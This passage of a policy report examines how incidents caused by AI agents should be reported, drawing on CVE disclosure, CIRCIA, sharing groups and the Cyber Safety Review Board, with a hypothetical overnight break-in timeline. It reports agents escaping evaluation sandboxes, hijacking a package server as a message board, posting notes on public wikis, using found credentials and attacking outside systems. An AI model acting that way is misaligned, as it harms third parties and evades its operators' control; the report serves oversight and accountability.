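4. An authorised organisation, often the maker itself, gives the flaw a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).
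5. The maker publishes the fix, and users install it.

A CVE number lets a hospital, a software maker and a government agency know that they are discussing the same flaw, and security tools can use it to check a network for that flaw automatically. The CVE catalogue gained more than 40,000 entries in 2024. But it depends heavily on US government money, and in April 2025 CISA extended the contract that funds it only hours before the contract was due to expire.

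Publishing a fix for a security flaw does not ensure that users install it. In March 2017, the maker of Apache Struts, a common web tool, disclosed a serious flaw and released a fix. Equifax, a credit agency, did not install the fix on one of its systems, and starting in May, attackers used the flaw to steal records on about 147 million people.

When an agent exploits a software flaw, the routine works with few changes. Although the agent found the flaw, the operator acts as the finder and sends the software's maker the relevant part of the trajectory. OpenAI did roughly this with its package server. The operator should ask for a short embargo, closer to seven days than 90, because other runs of the same model may find the same flaw. Agents that leave one another notes, as OpenAI's did, could also spread the discovery quickly.

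The Cyber Resilience Act may not treat such a flaw as exploited, because its definition requires reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" used the flaw without the system owner's permission. An agent that takes over a server to complete a task is arguably not malicious, and its operator didn't intend the takeover. Makers should report the flaw anyway, since a criminal can exploit it too. The operator also needs to tell the maker, because the maker's deadline starts only when it becomes aware.

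Outside researchers who find flaws in a product sometimes fear that its maker will sue them. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours for third-party evaluators of AI models, which would protect them legally when they work in good faith. This protection could encourage an evaluator to report a flaw in a developer's harness, but it shouldn't excuse an evaluator whose agent breaks into someone else's server.

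The routine works much less well for an agent's tendency to cross limits. A software flaw exists in known versions of a product, and its maker can change the code and test whether the attack still works. An agent's tendency to cross limits shows up in some runs and not others, and it depends on the task, instructions and tools as well as the model. Retraining may make it rarer, but a series of test runs in which the agent stayed within its limits would not prove that the tendency was gone.

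A disposition also has no single owner. The developer trains the model, the contractor sets an impossible task, and the deployer gives the agent a key with broad access. In AISI's test, models from two competing developers took out-of-scope actions under the same conditions, so neither developer could have fixed the whole problem alone. OpenAI repaired the flaw in its package server, but agents still used the new server as a message board.

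An embargo makes little sense when there is no fix to wait for. Operators who run the same model need to know about the behaviour immediately so that they can close network routes or remove credentials. A developer can tell them which model version is affected, under what conditions the behaviour occurs and how often, without publishing the method of escape.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), CVE's companion catalogue, might be a better model than CVE for recording agents' dispositions. CWE lists recurring kinds of mistake, such as missing permission checks, rather than individual flaws. An entry for "agent uses a credential it finds when its own access fails" could cover many models and help evaluators choose tests, but a hospital could not use it to determine whether its own agent was safe.

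### Sharing groups and the 2015 Act

Companies in many industries warn one another, without publishing the warnings, through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which began to appear after a 1998 presidential directive. A bank that sees an attack from a network address can send the address to the financial ISAC. The centre removes the bank's name and alerts other members, who can block the address the same day. Members label each item with a colour that shows who may see it, from red (only the people receiving it) to clear (anyone).

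In the krone case, Example Rates could use this arrangement without knowing that an agent was involved. It could share the network address and the time of the false rate, and other financial companies could search their logs for both. The arrangement would be less useful to the evaluation contractor, whose most valuable lesson might be that nobody had checked the network settings. An ISAC can circulate that lesson, but its members mostly expect to hear about attackers.

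The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages this sharing by protecting companies from lawsuits over it. The protection covers technical signs of a threat and defensive measures, if the company follows the Act's rules, including removing personal information it knows to be irrelevant. It does not cover the damage an incident causes. If the contractor shared the krone agent's network address under these rules, Example Rates could not sue it for sharing the address but could still sue it over the false rate.

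A temporary funding bill keeps the Act in force only until 11 December 2026. The Act was originally due to expire on 30 September 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Congress has let it lapse twice since then, and experts in a new Government Accountability Office report want a long-term renewal, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

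The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI to it. A coalition of 35 business associations supports the extension. A Senate vote to begin debating its own defence bill failed 50 to 46 in July, and debate had still not begun by early November. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports a second obstacle in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, says any long-term renewal must include a provision on speech.

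Companies that plan to share warnings about agents should therefore ask a lawyer whether the protection is still in force when they share. They should also cover confidentiality and permitted uses in their contracts with one another, because those terms would remain valid if the Act lapsed again.

Legal protection has not been enough to keep companies sharing. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The Act protected participants throughout that period. Members of a sharing group for agent incidents would soon stop contributing unless the group sent them something they could use, such as a list of network settings to check.

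The federal government is also setting up new groups. An executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to create a voluntary AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). CISA has set up an alliance called ANCHOR-CI to widen information sharing between government and critical infrastructure companies (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September*, 2026). Either group could pass on warnings about agents. The clearinghouse would be more useful if it admitted evaluation contractors and sandbox hosts, which the Frontier Model Forum does not admit.

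### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States tried applying the model of aviation accident investigations to cybersecurity. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022. Its members, who came from government and private companies, interviewed the organisations involved in major incidents and published findings and recommendations, but they could not fine anyone or require changes.

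The Board published three reports. The first, in 2022, examined a flaw in Log4j, free software used in a vast number of products. The second, in 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into large companies using fairly simple methods. The third, in 2024, covered a Chinese group that used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department.

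The Board's report on Microsoft is the best evidence that such a board can be useful. The Board found that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. In September 2023, Microsoft published a likely explanation of how the attackers got the key. It admitted to the Board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but corrected the public version only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft's president later told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the Board identified.

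Anthropic corrected its explanation of the July incidents largely on its own initiative. Another developer might do so only after outsiders had pressed it with questions for much longer than the six days METR and Redwood spent at OpenAI.

The Board had no power to demand documents or testimony, so it depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Biden administration asked Congress to give it limited subpoena power, but Congress never did. Microsoft cooperated, perhaps because a large government customer would have noticed a refusal. A small evaluation contractor or a foreign developer would have less reason to cooperate.

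Critics also objected to the Board's membership. Its private-sector members kept their jobs at companies that competed with, or sold security services to, the companies the Board might investigate. Members could step aside from a review, but that removed some of the people who knew the technology best. Biden's order had told the Board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies got into US agencies through a software update, but the Board never published a review of it. An AI board would face a worse shortage of independent experts, since a few developers employ many of the people who understand the most capable agents.

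In January 2025, the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the Board. The Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a series of Chinese break-ins at US telephone companies, and that work stopped without a public report. An executive order had created the Board, so the administration did not need Congress to end it.

Some members of Congress now want a replacement that would also cover AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports that the proposal follows a series of technology outages. If the bill puts the new board in statute and gives it subpoena power, it will fix the old board's two most limiting weaknesses. The new board would still review a handful of major events each year, and could not replace first notices or routine analysis.

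### When the reporter's own system is the source

CISA's draft rule requires the organisation that "experiences" an incident to report it. If the rule had been in force in July and covered both companies, Hugging Face would have had to report the break-in. OpenAI would have had to report what the agents did to its own systems, such as the takeover of the package server, but not what they did to Hugging Face.

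CIRCIA was written with victims in mind. According to lawyers at Hunton, the reports should let CISA help organisations under attack, look for trends and warn others. A hospital that reports a break-in may get assistance and usually some sympathy, but an operator that reports a break-in by its own agent is admitting that it may have harmed somebody. It can expect questions from investigators and a letter from the affected party's lawyers.

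CIRCIA bars litigants from using a company's report to CISA as evidence in court, which is a fair reward for a victim that helps to warn others. An operator's candid account should have similar protection, but the affected party should still be able to use the factual records, as in aviation. It can do so only if somebody has told it what happened, so the law should not protect an operator that informs the government but not Example Rates.

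The receiving body also has to read an operator's report differently from a victim's, because the operator is describing its own agent and precautions. The operator may choose the most favorable interpretation without lying, whereas a victim may misjudge an attack but seldom has a reason to make the attacker look careful. The affected party's logs are the obvious check on the operator's account, and the receiving body should be able to ask for them.

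One exclusion in CISA's draft suits agent incidents well without changes. A company need not report an event that somebody caused in good faith at the specific request of the affected system's owner, such as an authorised security test. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test, but Hugging Face had never agreed to it, so the exclusion would not have applied. This exclusion is better than the AI Kill Switch Act's blanket exemption for structured testing.

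Privacy law is a closer precedent than CIRCIA for an operator that has harmed others. Breach laws require a company that loses customers' records to tell the people affected, even if the company is partly to blame. CISA observes that privacy rules often require notice to those people, while national security rules usually require notice to a federal agency and have shorter deadlines. An operator whose agent has entered someone else's system should have to notify both the system's owner and the government within the shorter deadlines typical of national security rules.

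## Designing the reporting route

An operator whose agent has entered someone else's server needs to know whom to call, how soon, and what the consequences of reporting might be. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, dams, pesticides and healthcare, and identifies seven choices that any designer has to make. It does not cover attacks on AI systems, whistleblowing, or whether reporting is worthwhile, but its list works well as a checklist for designing agent incident reporting.

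| Wei and Heim's dimension | Options | Suggested choice for agent events |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or accountability for harm | A separate channel for each |
| Who reports, who receives | Companies, employees, victims, users, third parties, governments | Operators must report and anyone else may; one intake relays the reports |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three on one form |
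| How far the risk went | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm | Near misses and harm |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory from severity level 2, plus periodic counts; otherwise voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, with an anonymous option for individuals |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Fast warnings to everyone at risk; audits and penalties on a separate track |

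As an example for the fourth row, a network route that somebody left open on a machine is a hazard, and it becomes a situation when an agent starts running on that machine. If the agent then tries to get in through an outside company's login page, a failed attempt is a near miss and a successful one is a harm.

### Mandatory, voluntary or both

Wei and Heim find that few systems manage both learning and accountability, because the two goals require opposite designs. Engineers will not volunteer their mistakes if the agency that receives the reports fines people for them.

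The first reason to make reporting mandatory is that developers can see most AI hazards long before anyone else and have the least incentive to report them, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Mandatory reporting can also change companies' behaviour. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Where states closed that loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13%. An exemption for "structured testing" would likewise encourage AI companies to withhold reports.

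Voluntary reports cover what legislators did not foresee. Aviation's confidential reporting system is a well-known success, but the version NASA runs for railways has struggled. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies had joined by 2022, and some of those later left because they thought it achieved little. The programme protects employees who report from discipline, which would suit AI engineers, but this did not persuade most railways to join. AI companies might be even harder to recruit, since they compete fiercely and have almost no unions to press for such a programme.

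In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose three reporting channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents and could choose to report others, while the public, journalists and watchdogs could report anything they see. One authority would set a minimum list of questions, and each agency could add its own. Their reason for a shared minimum comes from US healthcare, where states adapted the same national list of serious events in different ways and nobody could combine the results. They also want automatic recorders in AI systems and an independent board to investigate major incidents.

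The German wiki case shows what each channel would have contributed. A mandatory channel would have required OpenAI to file a report once its staff recognised the agents' posts, probably around 21 June. Another developer could have used a voluntary channel to mention that its own agents had started leaving notes on public sites. The first report could have come through the public channel, because the moderator noticed the odd edits on 2 June. But he thought they were spam, which people don't report to an AI agency. A public form should therefore let people describe what changed and when, and the agency should work out whether an agent was responsible.

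Dixon and Frase wrote before AI agents were escaping sandboxes or using tools in unexpected ways, and they don't specify which incidents the mandatory channel should cover. A reporting trigger based on observable facts would fill that gap.

### Who may report

Whoever runs the agent should have to report, including an evaluation contractor. The contractor should also have to tell the developer at once, and one report could then count for both companies.

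Affected parties will often complain to the wrong organisation. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. The owner of a damaged server will probably write to the cloud host whose address appears in the log. Hosts should have to pass credible complaints to both their customer and the intake within a day.

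Employees need a way to report without going through their managers, because an engineer whose manager dismissed an alert may be the only person willing to report it. Wei and Heim find that fear of reprisals is a main reason people stay silent, and that it persists even when reporting is anonymous. Anonymity also makes it hard to ask follow-up questions, so the intake system could give each anonymous reporter a case number and a password for reading and answering messages.

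Overlapping reports are useful, too. US aviation collects reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife from at least 11 systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the central database and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported. Similarly, an affected party's report might contain a log entry that an operator left out.

### Choosing the receiving body

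Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, set four tests for a government body that receives safety reports: it should be able to keep the information secure, understand it, act on it, and act impartially. A body that handles escapes must also be able to reach affected parties quickly. The ratings in the table are judgements, since none of the bodies listed has handled many agent incidents.

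| Receiving body | Expertise | Enforcement power | Trust | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Good if it can hire engineers | Strong | Low for admissions of fault | Good among developers, poor among contractors |
| Security agency, such as CISA | Strong on intrusions, weaker on models | Limited | Fairly good | Good across many industries |
| Standards institute, such as NIST | Strong on testing models | None | Good | Poor for urgent warnings |
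| State office, such as California's Office of Emergency Services | Strong on emergencies, weak on AI | Depends on state law | Untested | Mostly one state |
| Independent investigator, modelled on the NTSB | Has to be built | None, but it needs power to demand records | High if a statute protects it | Depends on the statute |

Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that they expect to reflect badly on their own work, according to Wei and Heim. A body without regulatory duties has less to lose from such reports, but it cannot make a developer fix anything.

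No single candidate is good at everything, which seems to favour having several intakes. Staff at specialised intakes can ask better questions, and reporting would continue if a government closed one intake, as happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board. But an engineer whose agent has escaped onto the internet should not have to work out which form to send to which of five agencies.

The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a single point of contact for pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and it passes each report to the right agency. An intake for agent incidents could work the same way, and a single submission should satisfy every reporting deadline. In the United States, CISA would be the best host because it already deals with computer break-ins across many industries. It would forward the technical details to NIST's specialist centre, send regulators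 the reports that the law requires, and refer the worst cases to an independent investigator.

Voluntary reports of near misses should go straight to NIST rather than through this intake, just as pilots' confidential reports go to NASA rather than the FAA.

### Three clocks and a duty to look

A warning, a first notice and a set of findings take different amounts of work, so each needs its own deadline. The deadlines below run from detection and refer to the severity scale from 0 to 4.

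| Message | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to the affected party | 48 hours | 12 hours | At once, by phone |
| First notice to the intake | 72 hours | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Full findings | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days, with weekly updates |

The operator should notify the affected party first, because that party can change a password while the operator is still filling in the form. If the operator cannot identify the affected party in time, it should give the intake whatever it has, such as a network address, and ask for help. US banks already have to notify their regulator of serious cyber incidents within 36 hours, as Dixon and Frase note, so reporting a few known facts within 24 hours is demanding but realistic. Wei and Heim also favour a short early report that the operator can amend later.

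Detection should mean the moment when a person or automatic monitor at the operator or its contractor first had facts that met the trigger, even if lawyers had not yet agreed on a label. The flaw in this definition is that an operator could delay the reporting deadline by installing fewer monitors and reading fewer logs.

Requiring operators to look for incidents removes that advantage. For every run that could reach an outside system, the operator would check the network log within a day and have a person or a model review the agent's tool calls within seven days. If the operator skipped the review, the law would treat the seventh day as the date of detection. Aviation's 10-day limit for confidential reports works similarly.

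Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to review the run behind the false murder tip by 25 July and warn the police by 27 July. It told them on 7 October. The rule would have shortened the delay even more in the Medicare case. The security executive writing in TechRadar says OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, whereas a seven-day review and a warning within 12 hours would have taken about a week.

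Small operators can do much of this cheaply. The Vanguard USA reports that the US practices of October 2026 suggest placing canaries in test environments. A canary is a decoy, such as a fake password that no task requires, that triggers an alert when used. Large operators would need models to review millions of runs, and those models will miss some incidents. Operators should therefore be required to run a competent check, not to find every incident. An operator that ran one and later discovers an old incident should face no penalty for the delay. Otherwise its lawyers will advise it never to search its archives. Anthropic found most of its cases through such a search.

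### Protection for those who report

A law can give three kinds of protection to an operator that reports an incident. Immunity protects the operator from penalties and lawsuits over the incident. A limit on use allows a case against the operator but keeps the report out of evidence. Confidentiality only restricts who may see the report or learn who sent it, so it does little for an operator that the affected party has already identified.

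The 2026 investigations of OpenAI have made this choice urgent. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company under consumer protection law over the Hugging Face attack, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. He and 14 other Republican attorneys general had already told OpenAI to preserve its records. California also served a subpoena at the end of September. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A subpoena only demands information, and California has not found that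 OpenAI broke the law.

Opponents can argue that such investigations teach companies to keep quiet. OpenAI published its account in July, and the subpoenas followed. Wei and Heim find that companies and individuals commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability when deciding whether to report. In one survey, which measured stated intentions rather than behavior, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that expect a lawsuit may also deliberately keep fewer records. Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to disclose test results could discourage developers from testing thoroughly.

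California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes the opposite view. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he says developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out cyberattacks, even during testing. Arthur Goldstuck, a technology analyst quoted by ITWeb, wants penalties "like jail time". Full immunity would serve the public poorly, because a company could leave the same sandbox open three times, report it each time and never pay for the damage. Secrecy also has drawbacks, since manufacturers have used confidential settlements to hide product defects.

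After the first subpoena, OpenAI published the technical report it had promised, announced its disclosure framework, and revealed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. In CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, the company says it looks forward to giving California information. Its silence about the wiki began before any of these subpoenas. This case gives little support to the idea that investigations silence large developers, though outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI chose to leave out. A contractor with a dozen staff and no legal department might react differently.

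The two sides conflict less than they seem to. Alabama's subpoena asks for safety protocols, records of model behaviour and an account of the damage. None of that depends on an incident report, so a law could protect the report and still leave investigators everything they need. A sensible rule would have these parts:

- Following aviation's example, courts and investigators may use logs, dates and other facts, but not the operator's analysis of its own mistakes.
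- A voluntary near-miss report leads to no penalty, unless the conduct was deliberate.
- Employers may not punish staff who report.
- An operator loses its protection if it failed to warn the affected party on time, destroyed records or lied.

The last condition matters most, because it protects operators only if they warn the affected party. The law would also have to require operators to keep logs, or they could escape liability by keeping none. Only a statute can provide this protection across the United States, because an agency's promise would not bind the states or private plaintiffs.

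### Alerting other countries

An operator should warn an affected party abroad directly and immediately. Gomez and colleagues devised eight criteria for the separate question of whether governments should also alert one another. They began with 27 possible considerations from AI rules, incident databases and older systems in fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety. They kept a consideration if it affected the decision, had a precedent elsewhere, and was something officials could realistically find out in time. They kept nine, combining two into one criterion, and folded nine others into these. They dropped the remaining nine, including the actor's intent, which officials rarely know early on. International health rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

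An official works through the criteria in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international action is needed. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents, but the Hugging Face attack was not among them. Applying the criteria to it gives these answers:

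| Criterion | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the event? | Yes |
| 2. Is the field excluded, as military uses may be? | No |
| 3. Did a model assist with weapons of mass destruction, did someone copy out its weights, or did the developer lose control? | Arguable: the agents defeated OpenAI's isolation, but OpenAI could still shut them down |
| 4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? | Probably: agents had misused the package server before |
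| 5. Was there recognised harm, and was it severe? | Harm, yes; severe, probably not |
| 6. Does containing it require other countries? | Apparently not |
| 7. Did it cause irreversible harm across borders? | No sign of this |
| 8. Did it expose a weakness that others may share? | Yes: other developers run similar tests |

If the third answer is yes, the result is "escalate". If not, the last answer makes it an "alert". In the closest case that Gomez and colleagues tested, an agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its proposed code. They classed the case under loss of control but still rated it an alert, which suggests the lower result here. An official should send an alert immediately and upgrade it if the evidence supports that, rather than spend a day debating the definition.

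The fourth criterion deserves wider use because it lets officials assess small incidents together. ITWeb reports that OpenAI has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. One such case might not interest a foreign government, but 53 with a common cause could reveal a fault in a product that people use worldwide.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that different officials could still disagree about severity or control. Ten incidents are also a small test. The criteria are useful only if each country has someone to receive reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires countries to have a national reporting system before they join its international one. That would be too strict for AI, because many countries have no reporting rule. A named official with a phone that someone answers at night would be enough to receive alerts.

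### What reporters and the public get back

People stop reporting when nothing seems to happen, and some of the railways stopped for this reason. Whoever handles intake should confirm receipt within an hour, tell the reporter within a week whether others have reported the same problem, and explain what changed when the case closes.

Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute information should receive information from other developers. This discourages free-riding, but it would exclude every affected party and any new contractor that has had no incidents. Warnings should therefore go to anyone at risk, while detailed analyses could go only to contributors. Kolt and colleagues would also give different readers different versions. A government might see how a developer trained the model, while the developer's competitors would see only the hazard and the remedy.

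MeriTalk reports that NIST plans a forum for sharing lessons from incidents, with workshops and practice exercises. The forum could turn anonymised reports into exercises, which busy engineers are more likely to remember than a bulletin.

The intake should regularly publish figures for each severity level, the kinds of boundary agents crossed, and the time from event to detection. Short accounts of individual cases should name the operator when an outside party suffered harm, unless that would identify a victim who wants privacy. The intake should withhold working credentials, unrepaired flaws, the steps an agent took to get past a barrier, and any instructions that reliably provoke the behaviour. It should set a date to review each omission, perhaps after 90 days.

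### One night at a 12-person evaluator

Suppose a 12-person company in Boston tests agents for a large developer. Its sandbox allows connections to one outside address, where the company used to rent a server for a practice web shop. The company gave up the server last week, and the cloud host has since assigned the address to a plant nursery in the Netherlands. Nobody updated the list of permitted addresses. At 01:48 on a December night, an agent gets into the nursery's real order system and copies the details of 340 customers.

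The copied data makes this a level 3 event. The timetable assumes that the proposed intake exists and that the company has a phone rota and a blank notice ready.

| Time since detection | Boston time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 02:05 | A monitor notices an unusually large download and phones the engineer on call. All the clocks start. |
| 0:10 | 02:15 | She disables the run's credentials, closes its connections and pauses the harness. Then she copies the machine, turns off automatic deletion and wakes the founder. |
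| 0:40 | 02:45 | The founder finds the nursery's name on a page that the agent opened. It is 08:45 in the Netherlands. |
| 0:55 | 03:00 | He phones the nursery. A sales assistant suspects a scam and hangs up. He emails a warning with the time, the address and the account that the agent used. |
| 1:15 | 03:20 | He reads the known facts to the intake's duty officer, who gives him a case number. This is the first notice. |
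| 1:40 | 03:45 | The engineer tells the developer, which starts checking whether other contractors use the same set-up. |
| 2:10 | 04:15 | The duty officer has reached the nursery through the cloud host. The nursery's IT supplier closes the account and saves the logs. |
| 6:00 | 08:05 | Two colleagues take over, and the engineer and the founder go to bed. |
| 10:00 | 12:05 | The colleagues have checked 60 similar runs. Three reached the nursery's login page but went no further. They tell the nursery and the intake. |
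| 12:00 | 14:05 | The nursery receives a list of the copied records, which it needs for deciding whether to notify its customers and the Dutch data protection authority. |
| 24:00 | 02:05 the next day | The deadline for the first notice passes, nearly 23 hours after the company sent it. |

On the third day, the intake advises all evaluators to check that every address on their permitted lists still belongs to them. It does not mention Boston or the nursery. The company then has until day 60 to explain why nobody updated the list and what it has changed.

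Persuading the nursery is the hardest step, and the company cannot do it alone. The nursery already has a contract with the cloud host, so it is more likely to believe a call from the host. A reporting channel that accepts only web forms, and only during office hours, could not have helped.

The founder may also hesitate to make the first call because the developer is his biggest client and many contracts forbid suppliers to discuss tests without permission. He could lose hours waiting for someone at the client to wake up and give it. The law should void any contract term that delays a warning to an affected party or a notice to the intake. A lawyer can review the later reports, but the first two messages don't need review because they contain only facts from the logs.

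A company this small cannot improvise all of this during an incident in the middle of the night. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills that include the reporting steps. In one afternoon of practice, staff would probably discover that none of them knows the intake's number.

### Signs that a route is failing

A shortage of near-miss reports is an early sign of underreporting. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Incidents involving agents may not follow the same pattern, but if an intake receives 20 reports of break-ins and only five of failed attempts, operators are probably not looking for near misses or not admitting them.

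It is a bad sign when affected parties learn of an incident from the press. The body that receives reports should ask every affected party how it first heard about the incident, and publish the share that heard from the operator. It should also record who found each incident. If journalists and volunteer researchers keep finding cases before the operators do, the operators' duty to look for incidents is not working.

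The intake team can estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing two sources, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose operators report 40 incidents in a year and affected parties report 20, with 10 incidents on both lists. Operators have then reported half of the incidents that affected parties reported. If they also reported half of all incidents, the total is about 80 (40 × 20 ÷ 10), and 30 are missing from both lists. The true total could be higher because both groups are more likely to notice the most damaging incidents.

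Other problems show up in the reports themselves. If they all come from three large developers, contractors either do not know about the route or are afraid to use it. If first notices always arrive in the last hour before the deadline and contain almost no information, lawyers are probably writing them. If several operators report the same mistake six months after the intake's first warning about it, the warnings are not reaching the people who configure the sandboxes.

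## Forensic analysis for smaller organisations

The Boston evaluator could warn the Dutch nursery within hours because a warning needs only a few facts from the logs. The full findings are harder to produce because, by day 60, somebody has to read the trajectories, confirm exactly what the agent copied, and run enough replays to learn why it entered a real shop's order system. A company of 12 may have nobody who has done this work, and the nursery depends on its IT supplier.

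Small organisations lack different things depending on their role in the incident. The entries below are typical, and a particular company may lack more or less.

| Need | Affected firm | Small evaluator | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's trajectory | Has none | Has it, if the harness saved it | Often has to ask the vendor |
| Access to the model | None, and may not know which model it was | Can run it while the contract lasts | Can use the product, not examine the model |
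| Specialists | An IT supplier | Engineers who know agents but not forensics | Perhaps security staff who do not know agents |
| Computing power | Office machines | Rented machines, paid for by the client | Varies |
| A model willing to read attack data | None arranged | Perhaps the client's, if the contract allows it | None arranged |

Missing logs can't be replaced afterwards, however much an organisation spends. Saul (2026), who runs the team at Amazon's cloud business that helps customers respond to attacks, writes in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that customers lack records of their AI systems' prompts, replies, decisions and model versions. He adds that the customers who respond fastest prepared better and don't have more tools or bigger teams, which is encouraging for a company of 12.

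### Hugging Face and the models that refused

Hugging Face had the logs and the specialists but still had trouble investigating the July intrusion. Its alarm system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion. To work out what the agents had done, staff first sent the logs to leading models through commercial services. Hugging Face says the providers' safety filters blocked these requests, which contained real attack commands, because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

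Hugging Face's team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The team used it to run agents that rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, including any passwords, inside the company.

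Few affected firms could repeat Hugging Face's analysis. Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, and it also hired outside forensic specialists. The evidence it found was unusually good. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* covers about 17,600 actions, which the company recovered from the agents' logs on a code sandbox. In the krone case, Example Rates had only one line in its own log.

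A reader commenting on Hugging Face's notice asked whether a company with few graphics processors should bother building such a capability. Another replied that four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, would run GLM-5.2 well enough. Neither described a test, and a small business such as a plant nursery would not buy four of these computers.

GLM-5.2 also solved only part of the problem, because it could not tell Hugging Face which model had driven the agents.

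The refusals started an argument about safeguards. In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue says all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, objects to rules that restrict defenders while attackers can still get capable models. But attackers have also obtained help from AI models by pretending to do defensive work. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, wants developers to control who gets which capability instead of removing the safeguards.

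Kothari's answer is better for hosted models, because anyone could get past a filter that accepts the claim "I am investigating an attack". But it requires vetting, and companies with no security staff are the least likely to have applied in advance.

A company can avoid the vetting by using an open-weight model. Express Computer's *When the sandbox breaks* advises companies to test beforehand whether their chosen models will handle malicious code. A security team could do this in an afternoon with the records of an old attack. US government bodies and their suppliers also have reason to follow a bill in Congress, the China FIREWALL Act. According to MeriTalk, it would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. If the bill passed, a forensic firm that had built its tools around GLM-5.2 could lose its government clients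 or have to change models.

### What developers now offer defenders

OpenAI offered vetted access before the July attack. In April, its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participants in the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI added Hugging Face to the programme only after the two companies discovered they were investigating the same incident.

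In August, OpenAI introduced two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had found that the leading models often refused their requests. Blue is for ordinary defensive work, including incident response. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI called it the right starting point for most defenders. Red is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test defences. Anthropic has a similar arrangement with three levels. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response.

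The table compares the two entry levels as they stood around the start of December 2026. The details come from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Anthropic Defense Access |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals, companies, governments | Individuals and organisations with a paid account |
| Time to a decision | No stated target | Two days, as a target |
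| Newest models | Mostly standard safeguards; fewer refusals on older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Included |
| Work for clients | Not allowed; a separate partner programme exists | Needs a further approval for each service, which takes about a week |
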